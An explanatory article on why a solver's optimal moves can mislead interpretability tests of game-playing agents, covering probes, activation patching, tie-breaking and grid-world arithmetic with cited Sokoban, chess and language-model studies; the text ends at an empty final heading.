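# Why a solver's optimal moves can mislead tests of what a game-playing agent computes

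## Solvers, trained agents and the claims made about their internals

A game-playing agent is a program that takes in the state of a game and outputs a move. In most current research the program is a neural network, and nobody wrote the rule by which it picks its moves. Training adjusted its numerical weights, often millions of them, until the moves became good. Interpretability research tries to recover that rule by examining the inside of the network. To check their findings, researchers can often use a solver, a program that computes optimal moves, plans or values from the rules of the game. The solver's output can mislead them, because it depends on the game and not on how the network picks its moves. Something inside the network may match that output even though the network has not worked out the same thing, or researchers may find no match even though it has.

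### A task small enough to solve by hand

An agent starts in the bottom-left cell of a three-by-three grid with no interior walls, and its goal is the top-right cell. Each cell is a state, s, and in every state the agent has four actions, a: up, down, left and right. An action that would take the agent off the grid leaves it where it is. Every move earns a reward of −1 and the episode ends at the goal, so the shortest routes earn the highest total reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model agent on larger grids of this sort, 7 to 15 cells a side and mostly with walls.

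The value of a state under a policy, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, is the sum of rewards that the policy can expect from there on. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest such sum that any policy achieves. The optimal value of an action, Q*(s,a), is the total for taking a in s and playing as well as possible afterwards. In this task

Q*(s,a) = −1 + V*(s′),

where s′ is the cell the agent lands in, and V* is 0 at the goal. From the start, going up leads to a cell three moves from the goal, so Q*(start, up) = −1 − 3 = −4. Going right also gives −4. Down and left waste a move against the edge and give −5. The optimal set contains every action that shares the highest value:

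A*(s) = argmax Q*(s,a).

At the start, then, the optimal set is {up, right}, and there is a tie. (The notation is unlucky. The optimal set A*(s) has nothing to do with A*, the search algorithm that several of these studies use as their solver.) Here is the optimal set in each cell, with the number of moves still needed:

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | right (2) | right (1) | goal |
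| Middle row | up or right (3) | up or right (2) | up (1) |
| Bottom row | start: up or right (4) | up or right (3) | up (2) |

An agent that always goes up first and an agent that always goes right first choose differently in four of the eight cells, but both reach the goal in four moves. In general, optimal policies can choose different actions but share one value function. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) notes that breaking ties for the best action in every possible way produces every optimal policy.

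A solver usually returns one member of the set. A* always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves left, and if the estimate is never too high, the first route it completes is a shortest one. Incidental details, such as the order in which the program lists the moves, determine which shortest route it returns. A solver that prefers up to right will return up in all four tied cells, and swapping two lines of code would make it return right. A solver label is the move, plan or value that the solver returns, while a behaviour label is taken from what the agent itself goes on to do. Arghal and colleagues avoided the arbitrary choice by giving all optimal actions equal probability in their reference policy and accepting any of them as correct.

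### What researchers do to a trained network

A trained agent turns each input into successive layers of numbers, called activations, and the last layer determines the probability of each move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for about two billion steps on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that led to reward. The network has 1.29 million weights, and its design doesn't specify a search procedure. After training, it solved 99.3% of the ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set, so it plays well, but its moves are not always the ones a solver would choose. Arghal and colleagues instead used GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, as their agent and gave it the grid as text in a prompt.

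A probe is a small model, often no more than a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a label from the activations. On the grid, they would record one layer's activations in many states, attach a solver label or a behaviour label to each record, fit the probe on some of the records and score it on the rest. A high score shows that the label can be recovered from the layer, but how much that means depends on the power of the probe. Every optimal move on the small grid follows from the agent's coordinates, so a flexible probe could compute the move itself from a layer that holds only the coordinates. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend simple probes for this reason, with probes trained on random representations as a baseline. The choice of probe can change the result. When Arghal and colleagues tried to recover the contents of each cell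 of an 11 × 11 grid from the language model's activations, a linear probe got 39.1% right and a small neural network got 75.7%.

In activation patching, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it, a researcher picks two inputs that differ in one respect, runs the network on one and saves its activations, then runs it on the other while overwriting selected activations with the saved ones. On the grid, the two inputs might show the agent in the same cell with the goal in different corners. If copying one layer's activations turns the agent towards the other corner, that layer carries information the network uses. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the reverse direction tests whether they are necessary for it. If either of two components can produce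 the behaviour alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a researcher who ran only the test for necessity would miss both.

In ablation, the researcher instead sets activations to zero, or to their average over a dataset, and checks what the network can no longer do. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did a version of this to the same Sokoban network. Its memory consists of channels, each a map with one number per square of the board, and they had identified 59 channels that seemed to store future moves. Wiping what those channels carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and wiping a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped does not fully explain the difference. Such numbers depend on the method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness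 Metrics are not Robust* (2024), which counts patching as a type of ablation, argues that evaluations of circuits are sensitive to how researchers set up the ablation.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, with components as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges. A circuit claim is the claim that named parts of a network carry out a stated computation. In the Sokoban work, for example, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues argue that particular weights lengthen planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An ablation alone cannot establish such a claim. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a change in behaviour after a circuit is removed shows an effect on the inputs tested, but does not show that the behaviour is located only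 in that circuit.

### Plans, look-ahead and search

Much of the confusion about solvers comes from using "planning" for several things. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several possible plans, whole or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. Look-ahead, which falls between the two, means using representations of future moves to choose the present one, possibly along a single line of play. A heuristic picks an action from features of the present state without working out later consequences.

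"Up, up, right, right" is a plan for the small grid. An agent that chose the first "up" by a fixed rule and filled in the other three moves afterwards would have a plan without look-ahead, because the later moves played no part in the choice. If there is a wall in the top-middle cell, an agent could trace its usual route before moving, find the third step blocked, and start with "right" instead without examining where that leads. That agent has looked ahead along one line. An agent that lays out several routes, scores each and takes the best has searched. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found a plan that drives the agent's moves but no sign of search, though they have low confidence in the second finding.

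### Four claims, one label

Researchers use solver labels to support at least four different claims about a network, or about one layer of it:

- it represents the optimal move;
- it represents the move it will make;
- it uses that representation to choose the move;
- it finds the move by search.

On the grid, each claim in this list can be true while the next one is false, but it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

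Suppose a middle layer encodes "right" whenever the agent is in the top-left cell, where right is the only optimal move, but a later layer responds to another feature of the input, overrides this and sends the agent down. The middle layer then represents the optimal move, not the one the agent will make. The difference is even clearer in agents that draw their moves at random from the network's probabilities. The draw happens after the network has finished, so no activation can represent the chosen move.

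A layer can also hold a copy of the coming move that nothing later in the network uses. A probe will find the copy, but patching it will change nothing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this pattern in vision networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, yet patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped answers even where probes recovered little. Arghal and colleagues found a similar pattern on their grids. Their probes recovered a rough map and some of the upcoming moves from single layers, at text positions just before and just after the model's reasoning, but patching single layers at similar positions did not change the moves. Patching changed them only when applied to all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid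 or immediately before the answer. These experiments were preliminary, and the model may well use the information in a form too spread out for a one-layer patch to change. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues generally that interventions, not decodability, are the right test of whether a network uses a feature.

The agent that always goes up first also illustrates the last pair. One unit inside it compares the agent's row with the goal's row and signals "up" if the agent is lower and "right" if not. The network outputs the move that the unit signals, and patching the unit changes the move. So the network represents its move, uses the representation, and plays optimally from all eight cells, but it does this with a heuristic, without evaluating a second route.

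A claim further down the list also does not guarantee the ones above it. For example, an agent that searches thoroughly using a mistaken map of the grid finds its move by search, but it may never represent the optimal move.

### Errors are relative to a claim

A false negative means concluding that a network lacks a representation or computation it has, and a false positive means concluding that it has one it lacks. These terms describe conclusions rather than probe scores, since the same score can be sound evidence for one claim and misleading for another.

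When the agent goes up first and the solver breaks ties towards up, a probe trained on the solver's labels can score perfectly. That score correctly shows that the optimal move can be recovered from the network, but it is a false positive if taken to show that the network searches. With the same solver and the agent that goes right first, a layer might store only the agent's next move. A probe for the solver's labels can then do no better on this layer than predict "up" in every cell, which it could do without the layer. This result correctly shows that the layer does not encode the solver's choice, but concluding that the layer does not encode the agent's next move would be a false negative. So would concluding that it does not encode an optimal move, because going right was also optimal. Barez and colleagues list both errors among the inappropriate uses of probing: inferring from a good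 score that the model uses a property, and inferring from a poor score that the property is absent.

### Why researchers use solver labels anyway

Solver labels are exact because a puzzle with fixed rules and everything in view has a definite shortest solution length. Arghal and colleagues chose fully visible grids partly because standard algorithms can then compute the optimal policy. Solver labels also take less work to produce than human annotation. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran A* on their Sokoban levels, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor, and published the solutions, so others can reuse them.

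The strongest attraction of solver labels is probably that they don't depend on the network, so researchers can use the same labels to compare two networks, or one network at successive stages of training. Labels based on an agent's behaviour change with every agent, and they are almost trivial to recover near the output because the last layers produce the move. A solver can also supply values for moves the agent never makes, which are missing from any record of its play. Chess is a partial exception to the exactness of solver labels. Endgame tablebases, which store the outcome of every position with only a few pieces left, are exact, but for fuller boards researchers rely on strong chess engines, whose evaluations are very good estimates.

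## What a probe score shows when solver and agent usually agree

A strong agent makes the solver's move in most states, so a probe that scores well on solver labels will usually score well on behaviour labels too. Whether the network represents the optimal move and whether it represents the move it will make are still separate questions, and a score on whichever labels are easier to obtain can't settle both. Simple arithmetic shows how much the answers can differ.

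### How far the two scores can differ

Assume for now that every tested state has exactly one optimal move. Each state then has three moves to compare: the probe's prediction, the solver label and the behaviour label. Let a be the probe's accuracy on solver labels, b its accuracy on behaviour labels, and p the agreement rate. A reader of a published result may know only a and p, but these two values limit what b can be.

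The limits arise because any two matches imply the third. If the probe's prediction equals the solver label, and the solver label equals the agent's move, then the prediction equals the agent's move. So a state can have zero, one or three matches.

For the lower limit, the probe misses the solver label in a share 1 − a of the states, and the agent departs from it in a share 1 − p. Even if these never overlap, a share a + p − 1 is left over, and there all three moves are the same. For the upper limit, consider the states in which either the probe or the agent matches the solver, but not both. The probe can't match the agent in any of these, and they make up at least |a − p| of the total. Therefore

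a + p − 1 ≤ b ≤ 1 − |a − p|,

with 0 as the lower limit if a + p − 1 is negative.

Take 1,000 states, with a = 90% and p = 95%. The limits are 85% and 95%. In the 950 states where solver and agent agree, the two labels are identical, so the probe gets the same score on both. Any difference between a and b comes from the other 50, the disagreement states. If the probe matches the solver in s of them and the agent in g of them, then b = a + (g − s)/1,000. Here are four probes that all score 90% on solver labels:

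| Matches solver (of 50) | Matches agent (of 50) | Matches neither (of 50) | Accuracy on agent's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 90% |
| 6 | 40 | 4 | 93.4% |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% |

The probes in the top and bottom rows read quite different information from the network, but someone who saw only the 90% could not tell them apart.

### A perfect readout that looks poor, and a good score the probe earned itself

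Suppose a layer stores the agent's next move and the probe reads it without error. Then b is 1, which the upper limit allows only if a = p, so the probe's score on solver labels equals the agreement rate. This matters little at 95% agreement. But if the agent plays the optimal move in only 60% of states, the probe scores 60%, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer holds only a rough guess at the next move.

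Suppose the layer holds only a copy of the board, and a flexible probe works out the optimal move from it in 90% of states. If p is 95%, then by the lower limit, this probe must predict at least 85% of the agent's own moves. A researcher who also checks the probe against behaviour labels will see another high score, and may report that the layer encodes the agent's next move. The check doesn't prevent this false positive because it averages over all the states.

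Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B on a 9 × 9 grid where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. They fitted a model that gives each state a value, computed as a weighted sum of the network's activations, and predicts that the agent will tend to move to the neighbouring state with the highest value. When fitted to the agent's own actions, using activations from the end of its reasoning, the model predicted 45.2% of held-out actions, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. It did substantially better when fitted to a planner's optimal actions. Using only the planner's actions would therefore have overstated how well these activations predict what the agent does. Some of the difference is probably noise, since the agent sampled its actions with some randomness and the planner did not.

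### Scoring the disagreement states

The remedy is to score the probe separately on states where the solver and agent disagree, against both the solver's move and the agent's, and to count how often its prediction matches neither. This count is needed because, in a game with thirty legal moves, a prediction that differs from the solver's move may also differ from the agent's.

The probe should still learn from the ordinary mix of states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Masked by Consensus* that when there are two possible labels and a probe is trained only on disagreement cases, each label is always the reverse of the other, so the probe can predict either by detecting the other and flipping it. They therefore trained on all cases and filtered only the test set. They tested whether a language model's activations predict the correctness of its own answers better than another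 model's activations do. On full test sets the two kinds of probe did about equally well, which suggested that a model has no private information about its own correctness. But both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On the remaining questions, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics, so the full test sets had produced a false negative at least for factual questions.

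In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the arithmetic task, a Bob prompt called for accepting sums whose first digit was one too high. They then trained probes only on Alice prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the training data didn't determine which of the two a probe would track. On Bob prompts where the two differ, probes on middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while probes on later layers were less predictable. Probes trained on the same labels can therefore track different things depending on the layer.

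Having few disagreement states limits what the test can show. If the probe matches the agent in 40 of 50 disagreement states, that is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 11 points either way. This is enough to show that the probe matches the agent more often than it matches the solver, which it can match in at most 10 of the 50, but not to distinguish a probe that matches the agent 75% of the time from one that does so 85% of the time. Halving the margin requires 200 disagreement states, which at 95% agreement means testing 4,000 states. Even more are needed if many of the states come from the same few games, because neighbouring positions resemble each other. Resampling whole games rather than single states gives a more accurate interval, and Okcu and colleagues did this with their trajectories.

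### The objection that disagreement states are unusual

The agent errs in disagreement states, and is often close to choosing a different move, so these states are not a random sample. A probe trained mostly on routine states may do badly on them for reasons unrelated to the solver or the agent. Ashuach and colleagues found that their scores dropped substantially on disagreement questions, and they attribute the drop to the models' greater uncertainty about them.

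States where the solver and agent disagree tend to be difficult, which is a good reason not to compare a probe's score on them with its score on all the others. It is a weaker reason to distrust a comparison between the solver's move and the agent's move as labels, because the probe faces the same states in both cases. However, the result of that comparison may not extend to easier positions. A layer might encode the agent's move in hard positions and something closer to the optimal move in easy ones, and the probe's score on the easy ones wouldn't show this because the two labels are the same there. One partial check is to pick agreement states in which the agent was about as uncertain as in the disagreement states, and see whether the probe's overall accuracy drops there too.

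Researchers can also create more cases where the solver and agent disagree, by generating boards on which the agent tends to err or by using an earlier checkpoint of the agent, though that is strictly a different network. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on truthfulness probes, recommends designing the task so that the symbol a model outputs is not correlated with the correct answer.

A probe's largest errors can reveal differences between an agent and a solver that average accuracy hides. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, to predict the score that the chess engine Stockfish gives a position. They looked at the most extreme 0.05% of the errors. In 12 of these positions the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's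 score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because its search plays the exchange out, while AlphaZero's network has more need to account for it. The probe had apparently picked up a real difference between the network and the engine. McGrath and colleagues caution that the case is likely to be exceptional, and that many prediction errors are just failures of the probe.

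### Controls, and what each one excludes

If a probe matches the solver in most disagreement states, the layer may encode the optimal move, or the probe may be computing it from other information. Several controls can help distinguish these two explanations, and all are more useful when researchers also run them on the disagreement states.

The easiest check is to compare the probe with a rule that always guesses the most common label. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes agents trained by reinforcement learning, reports (acc − maj)/(1 − maj), where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the rule's accuracy. If 80% of the labels are "up", a probe with 90% accuracy scores 0.5, because it achieves only half of the possible improvement over the rule.

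A probe on the raw observation, a control that researchers have also used in Sokoban, tests whether the label was just as easy to read before the network processed the input. McGrath and colleagues ran this control for chess and found that piece counts were trivial to recover from the input, but that many other concepts could be recovered more accurately from inner layers. The control can't show that the network added information, because activations computed from an input never contain more information about a label than the input does, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A network can make the information easier to extract, though. A simple hand-made predictor is also a useful control. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) compares its probes for the value of an action with Manhattan distance, the number of steps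 to a goal if there were no obstacles, and finds that the probes still do well where the agent has to take a detour.

A probe on an untrained network rules out a different explanation, that the architecture alone makes the label readable. Random weights still mix the input into many new combinations, some of which a linear probe may be able to use. In chess, for example, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes on a network with random weights were notably more accurate for the first two moves of a line than for later ones. But subtracting this baseline does not turn a score into a measure of importance. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) retrained Stockfish's network without any positions that showed a given concept, such as only one side having a bishop pair, and measured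 how much playing strength it lost. Across six concepts, the accuracy of a neural-network probe had a correlation of 0.73 with this loss, and 0.72 after they subtracted the untrained baseline.

Limiting the probe's capacity makes it harder for the probe to compute the answer itself, but produces more false negatives. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, although the rebuilt board showed that the information was still there. A small neural-network probe did much better. Pimentel and colleagues argue for always using the most accurate probe available, since any weaker one underestimates the information present. That is right for measuring how much information there is, but it seems wrong for testing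 what the network has computed, because the best possible probe would find the optimal move in a plain copy of the board. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that accuracy and simplicity are each easy to maximize alone, and that researchers should consider the trade-off between them.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them for language in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained probes to predict it. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. When the real task was labelling words by part of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on it and 71.2% on the random task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network had nearly the same real accuracy, 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the random task, for a selectivity of 4.5.

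In a grid game, the equivalent is to assign a random move to each cell and keep it fixed across boards. This repetition is essential because no probe, however powerful, can beat chance if every test state is new and has its own random label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences, and its control probes stay at the baseline while the real ones score close to 100%. This rules out artefacts of label frequency and of position in the sequence, but gives little evidence about what else the probe could compute.

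Later work has questioned selectivity itself. Pimentel and colleagues object that it penalises probes for memorising, and that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which has little in common with the real task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. When they replaced a trained GPT-2 with a copy with random weights, a linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, so control accuracy also depends on the representation. A more basic problem for solver labels is that optimal moves, unlike random labels, follow rules. A linear probe may be very poor at memorising a random move for every cell and still be able to compute "up if the goal is higher, otherwise right" from two coordinates. High selectivity therefore does not exclude the false positive in which the probe itself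 works out the move.

### Why decodable information may go unused

None of these controls shows that the agent uses what the probe has found. Training adjusts a network to improve its output, so a network with spare capacity has little pressure to discard information its output doesn't depend on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense was useless for the task. A probe recovered tense from one of these models with 82.2% accuracy, against 82.4% for the same kind of model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of this accuracy came from the models' pretrained word representations. But in an artificial task without pretrained representations, probes still detected a letter that the experimenters had inserted at random, though less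 well in smaller networks.

Information that an agent has but doesn't use would show up in states where the agent and solver disagree. *Represented but Not Used* sorts decisions by whether the agent chose the better action and whether the probe identified it, and finds cases where the probe was right and the agent was wrong. Okcu and colleagues describe three failures where the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

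*When Does Reward Teach State?* tests whether the agent uses the information a probe reads by editing the activations along the probe's direction, checking whether the action changes as predicted, and comparing the effect with that of an equally large edit in a random direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into separate features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. In Okcu and colleagues' grid world, transplanting reasoning text from another decision usually changed the agent's action, but editing the activations they tested gave only limited control over the action.

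## Several optimal moves and a single solver label

The arithmetic so far assumed that every state has exactly one optimal move. In many tasks most states have more than one, so an agent can differ from the solver without making a mistake. Suppose that a share t of the states have two optimal moves and the rest have one, that the agent never errs, and that the solver's tie-breaking is unrelated to the agent's preferences. The agreement rate is then 1 − t/2. If 60% of the states are tied, the agent matches the solver label only 70% of the time, even though all its moves are optimal.

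### Where ties come from

Some ties come from symmetry. On an empty noughts-and-crosses board, the four corners are equally good first moves because rotating the board turns any corner into any other. Other ties arise because the order of moves doesn't matter. If the goal is two cells to the right and one cell down on an open grid, "right" and "down" are both optimal because the agent needs both and can make them in either order, even though no symmetry links them. A Sokoban player can often push two distant boxes to their targets in either order too.

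Detours of equal length are also common. When a wall stands between the agent and the goal, going round either end may take the same number of moves. These ties matter more, since the two routes may share almost no cells until they meet near the goal.

Ties from move order multiply quickly. If the goal is three cells right and three cells down from the start on an open grid, every shortest path has six moves, three of them to the right, so there are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 such paths. The table gives the number of shortest paths from each cell, with the start in the top-left corner. Each entry outside the goal's row and column is the sum of the entries to its right and below it.

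| Still to go | 3 right | 2 right | 1 right | 0 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 down | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 down | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 down | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 down | 1 | 1 | 1 | goal |

Two optimal planners that each pick one of the 20 paths at random pick the same path 5% of the time. If they instead toss a coin in each tied cell, paths along the edge become more likely, but the planners match only 6.6% of the time.

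This matters most when researchers probe for whole plans. Suppose a layer stores the agent's six-move plan and a probe reads it without error. If the probe is scored against a path that the solver picked at random from the 20, it gets the first move right 50% of the time, the first two 26%, the first three 14%, the first four 8% and the whole plan 5%. These scores look like those of a network that partly encodes its next move and barely encodes later ones. Concluding that the network plans only a step or two ahead would be a false negative caused by the solver's tie-breaking.

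Arghal and colleagues avoided this by taking the labels for their plan probes from the moves the language model later made. The best score was 66.5% for the first move and 7.3% for the first five moves together, where random guessing would score 0.1%. Ties may still have lowered these scores, because the model reasons again before each move and its outputs are partly random. In a tied cell, it can easily depart from a plan it held at the start.

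### Which moves tie depends on what the solver measures

A chess endgame tablebase that stores only win, draw or loss gives every winning move the same value. One that stores the distance to checkmate ranks the move that mates soonest highest, which breaks most of the ties. Other tablebases store the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move, and this can put the same winning moves in a different order. All of these tablebases are exact, but the moves that count as optimal can differ from one to another.

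The grid works the same way. With a reward of −1 per move, only steps along a shortest path are optimal. If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 at the goal, with no penalty for moving and no time limit, all four actions tie in every cell, because an agent that moves away from the goal can always return.

A network trained on values with many ties may reflect those ties in its play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes networks of up to 270 million parameters trained to predict the win percentage that Stockfish gives each legal move. The agent plays the move with the highest prediction, without explicit search. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves instead of an ordinary score, and the researchers mapped all forced mates to 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same label.

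In winning positions, the agent sometimes chose almost at random among the winning moves. In one game, the smallest network could have mated in three moves with a knight check but chose a different knight check that mated in five. It had no record of its earlier moves, so it could follow one winning plan on one move and a different plan on the next. Ruoss and colleagues report that the agent sometimes drew or even lost such games, because small chances of a mistake add up as a game goes on. If moves are judged only by whether they lead to a win, draw or loss, a player can choose an optimal move every time and never deliver mate.

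Suppose a researcher probes this network using labels from a tablebase that measures distance to mate. The probe may often fail to identify the fastest mate, and the researcher may conclude that the network doesn't recognise forced mates. But the network may well recognise both mates as wins, since its training didn't favour either one. Researchers should use a solver whose measure matches the one the agent learned from, if there was one, or at least say how the two differ.

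The same project shows that behaviour labels need care too. To stop the aimless play, the researchers added a rule for games on the chess site Lichess. If the network's top five moves all had predictions above 99%, and Stockfish confirmed this, the agent played whichever of them Stockfish rated highest. The recorded move in those positions is therefore Stockfish's choice, so anyone who took behaviour labels from the game records would find perfect agreement with Stockfish that is not evidence about the network.

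### Near-ties

Exact ties are only the extreme case. Let a₁ be the best move in a state and a₂ the second best. The gap is

g(s) = Q*(s,a₁) − Q*(s,a₂).

The gap in value between the best and second-best moves is 0 at a tie. On a grid, routes of 30 and 32 moves do not tie, but an agent whose distance estimates are off by a few moves will choose between them almost as if they did. The solver still labels the shorter route right and the longer one wrong, just as it would if the second-best move led to a dead end.

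In chess, the label becomes unreliable when the top moves are nearly equal, because on a full board the engine's values are estimates. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each legal move and did not clear its stored results between moves, which made its evaluations less accurate for the moves it considered first. When two moves were nearly equal, the order of evaluation could therefore decide which one was labeled best. The researchers broke exact ties arbitrarily and counted only the resulting move as correct. In one experiment, a network with 9 million parameters chose that move in 63.0% of test positions. It must have chosen a move at least as good by Stockfish's values in at least that share of positions, but the figure doesn't show how much higher the share was.

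A test can accept any move within some tolerance of the best one, but which moves it accepts then depends on the scale. Stockfish measures advantage in hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues convert an advantage of c hundredths to a win percentage of 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368208c)). Going from 0.2 to 0.3 pawns ahead raises this percentage by 0.92 points, while going from 10 to 11 pawns ahead raises it by only 0.74. A tolerance of 0.8 points would therefore reject a move that is a tenth of a pawn worse than the best in the first case and accept one that is a whole pawn worse in the second, whereas a tolerance of half a pawn would accept the first move and reject the second.

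It is probably better to show how the results change with the gap than to fix a tolerance. If the agent departs from the solver mostly where the gap is small, imprecise values are enough to explain the departures. Departures where the gap is large need another explanation, such as an incorrect representation of the board or a different objective.

### Two scores for the same agent

In their grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues measured the same agent in two ways that treat ties differently. They generated ten random grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, from fully open grids to mazes without loops. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, chose one move at a time and made ten attempts at each grid. An attempt ended when the agent reached the goal or had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest path required. The researchers used A* to find the optimal moves.

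Their first measure, accuracy, is the share of the agent's moves that are in the optimal set. An agent that always goes right first and one that picks at random between right and down can therefore both score 100%.

The second measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's policy and the reference policy, which is uniform over the optimal moves. For two probability distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

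JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

measured in bits. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no move in common.

In a cell where right and down are both optimal and the agent always goes right, p = (1, 0), q = (½, ½) and m = (¾, ¼). The first sum is log₂(4/3) = 0.415, and the second is ½ log₂(2/3) + ½ log₂ 2 = 0.208. Their average is a divergence of 0.31 bits, although the agent always plays an optimal move. Because the divergence is symmetric, an agent that splits its moves evenly between the only optimal move and one wrong move gets the same 0.31 bits. Averaged divergence therefore can't distinguish a harmless preference among optimal moves from frequent mistakes.

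Small samples add to the problem. Arghal and colleagues estimated the agent's policy in each cell from how often it chose each move across all attempts at that grid. If the agent passes through a tied cell once, the estimate puts all the probability on one move and the divergence is 0.31 bits, even if the agent tosses a fair coin there. That agent's expected divergence is 0.16 bits with two visits and 0.02 bits with ten. Attempts on open grids can spread over many paths, so some cells may get only one or two visits.

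On fully open grids the agent's accuracy was 100%, so any divergence there must have come from its choices among equally good moves or from the small samples. In mazes without loops its accuracy was 66.6%. Divergence rose with wall density, and ties cannot have caused this, because they are most common on open grids and absent from mazes without loops. The rise with grid size is harder to interpret, because ties can also become more common as grids grow. On an open square area with m cells a side, (m − 1)/(m + 1) of the cells outside the goal have tied optimal moves, which is 67% for m = 5 and 86% for m = 13. Ties may therefore have contributed to the rise, but they can't explain why accuracy also fell on larger grids.

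One way to remove the penalty is to compare the agent with the closest optimal policy instead of the uniform one. That reference keeps the agent's preferences among optimal moves and drops its mistakes, so the agent that always goes right scores 0. Researchers can then report the preferences separately.

Neither measure is good at detecting a directional habit. Arghal and colleagues also rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of their measures changed significantly, and they take this as evidence that the agent relies on task-relevant information and not on incidental features of a grid. But an agent that always goes right first would be equally accurate on a grid and its transpose, with about the same average divergence, even though transposing exchanges right and down. To find the habit, one has to check whether the agent's choice in each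 tied cell changes along with the grid.

### A useless key on one of two equal paths

Arghal and colleagues also looked at what influences the choice, using three kinds of grid that contained a key. In the first, the agent needed the key to open a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The second had no door, so the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs.

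The third grid had two optimal paths with a useless key on one of them, and the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. No solver label could capture this preference, because the key changed neither the rewards nor the length of either path. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because collecting keys is common in games.

The strength of the evidence depends on what the agent would have done without the key. With about 100 runs, the margin of error on 67.3% is about 9 points, which excludes an even split. An even split may be the wrong comparison, though, because the agent might have favoured that side of the grid anyway, and the paper doesn't report how often it took the same path when the key was absent. The cells visited in runs with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average. Because the agent's moves are partly random, two runs without the key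 would also differ to some extent, but the paper doesn't report their overlap. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference of about four runs that could easily be chance.

The design is still good, and it could also work for probes. A researcher can train a probe on behaviour labels and then test it only in tied states. Knowing the optimal set does not help the probe predict which optimal move the agent will take, so a probe that does better than always guessing the agent's most common choice must be using information related to the agent's own preference. Unlike most disagreement states, tied states need not be hard, and the agent can play perfectly in them while still revealing how it differs from the solver.

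### Labels that accept the whole optimal set

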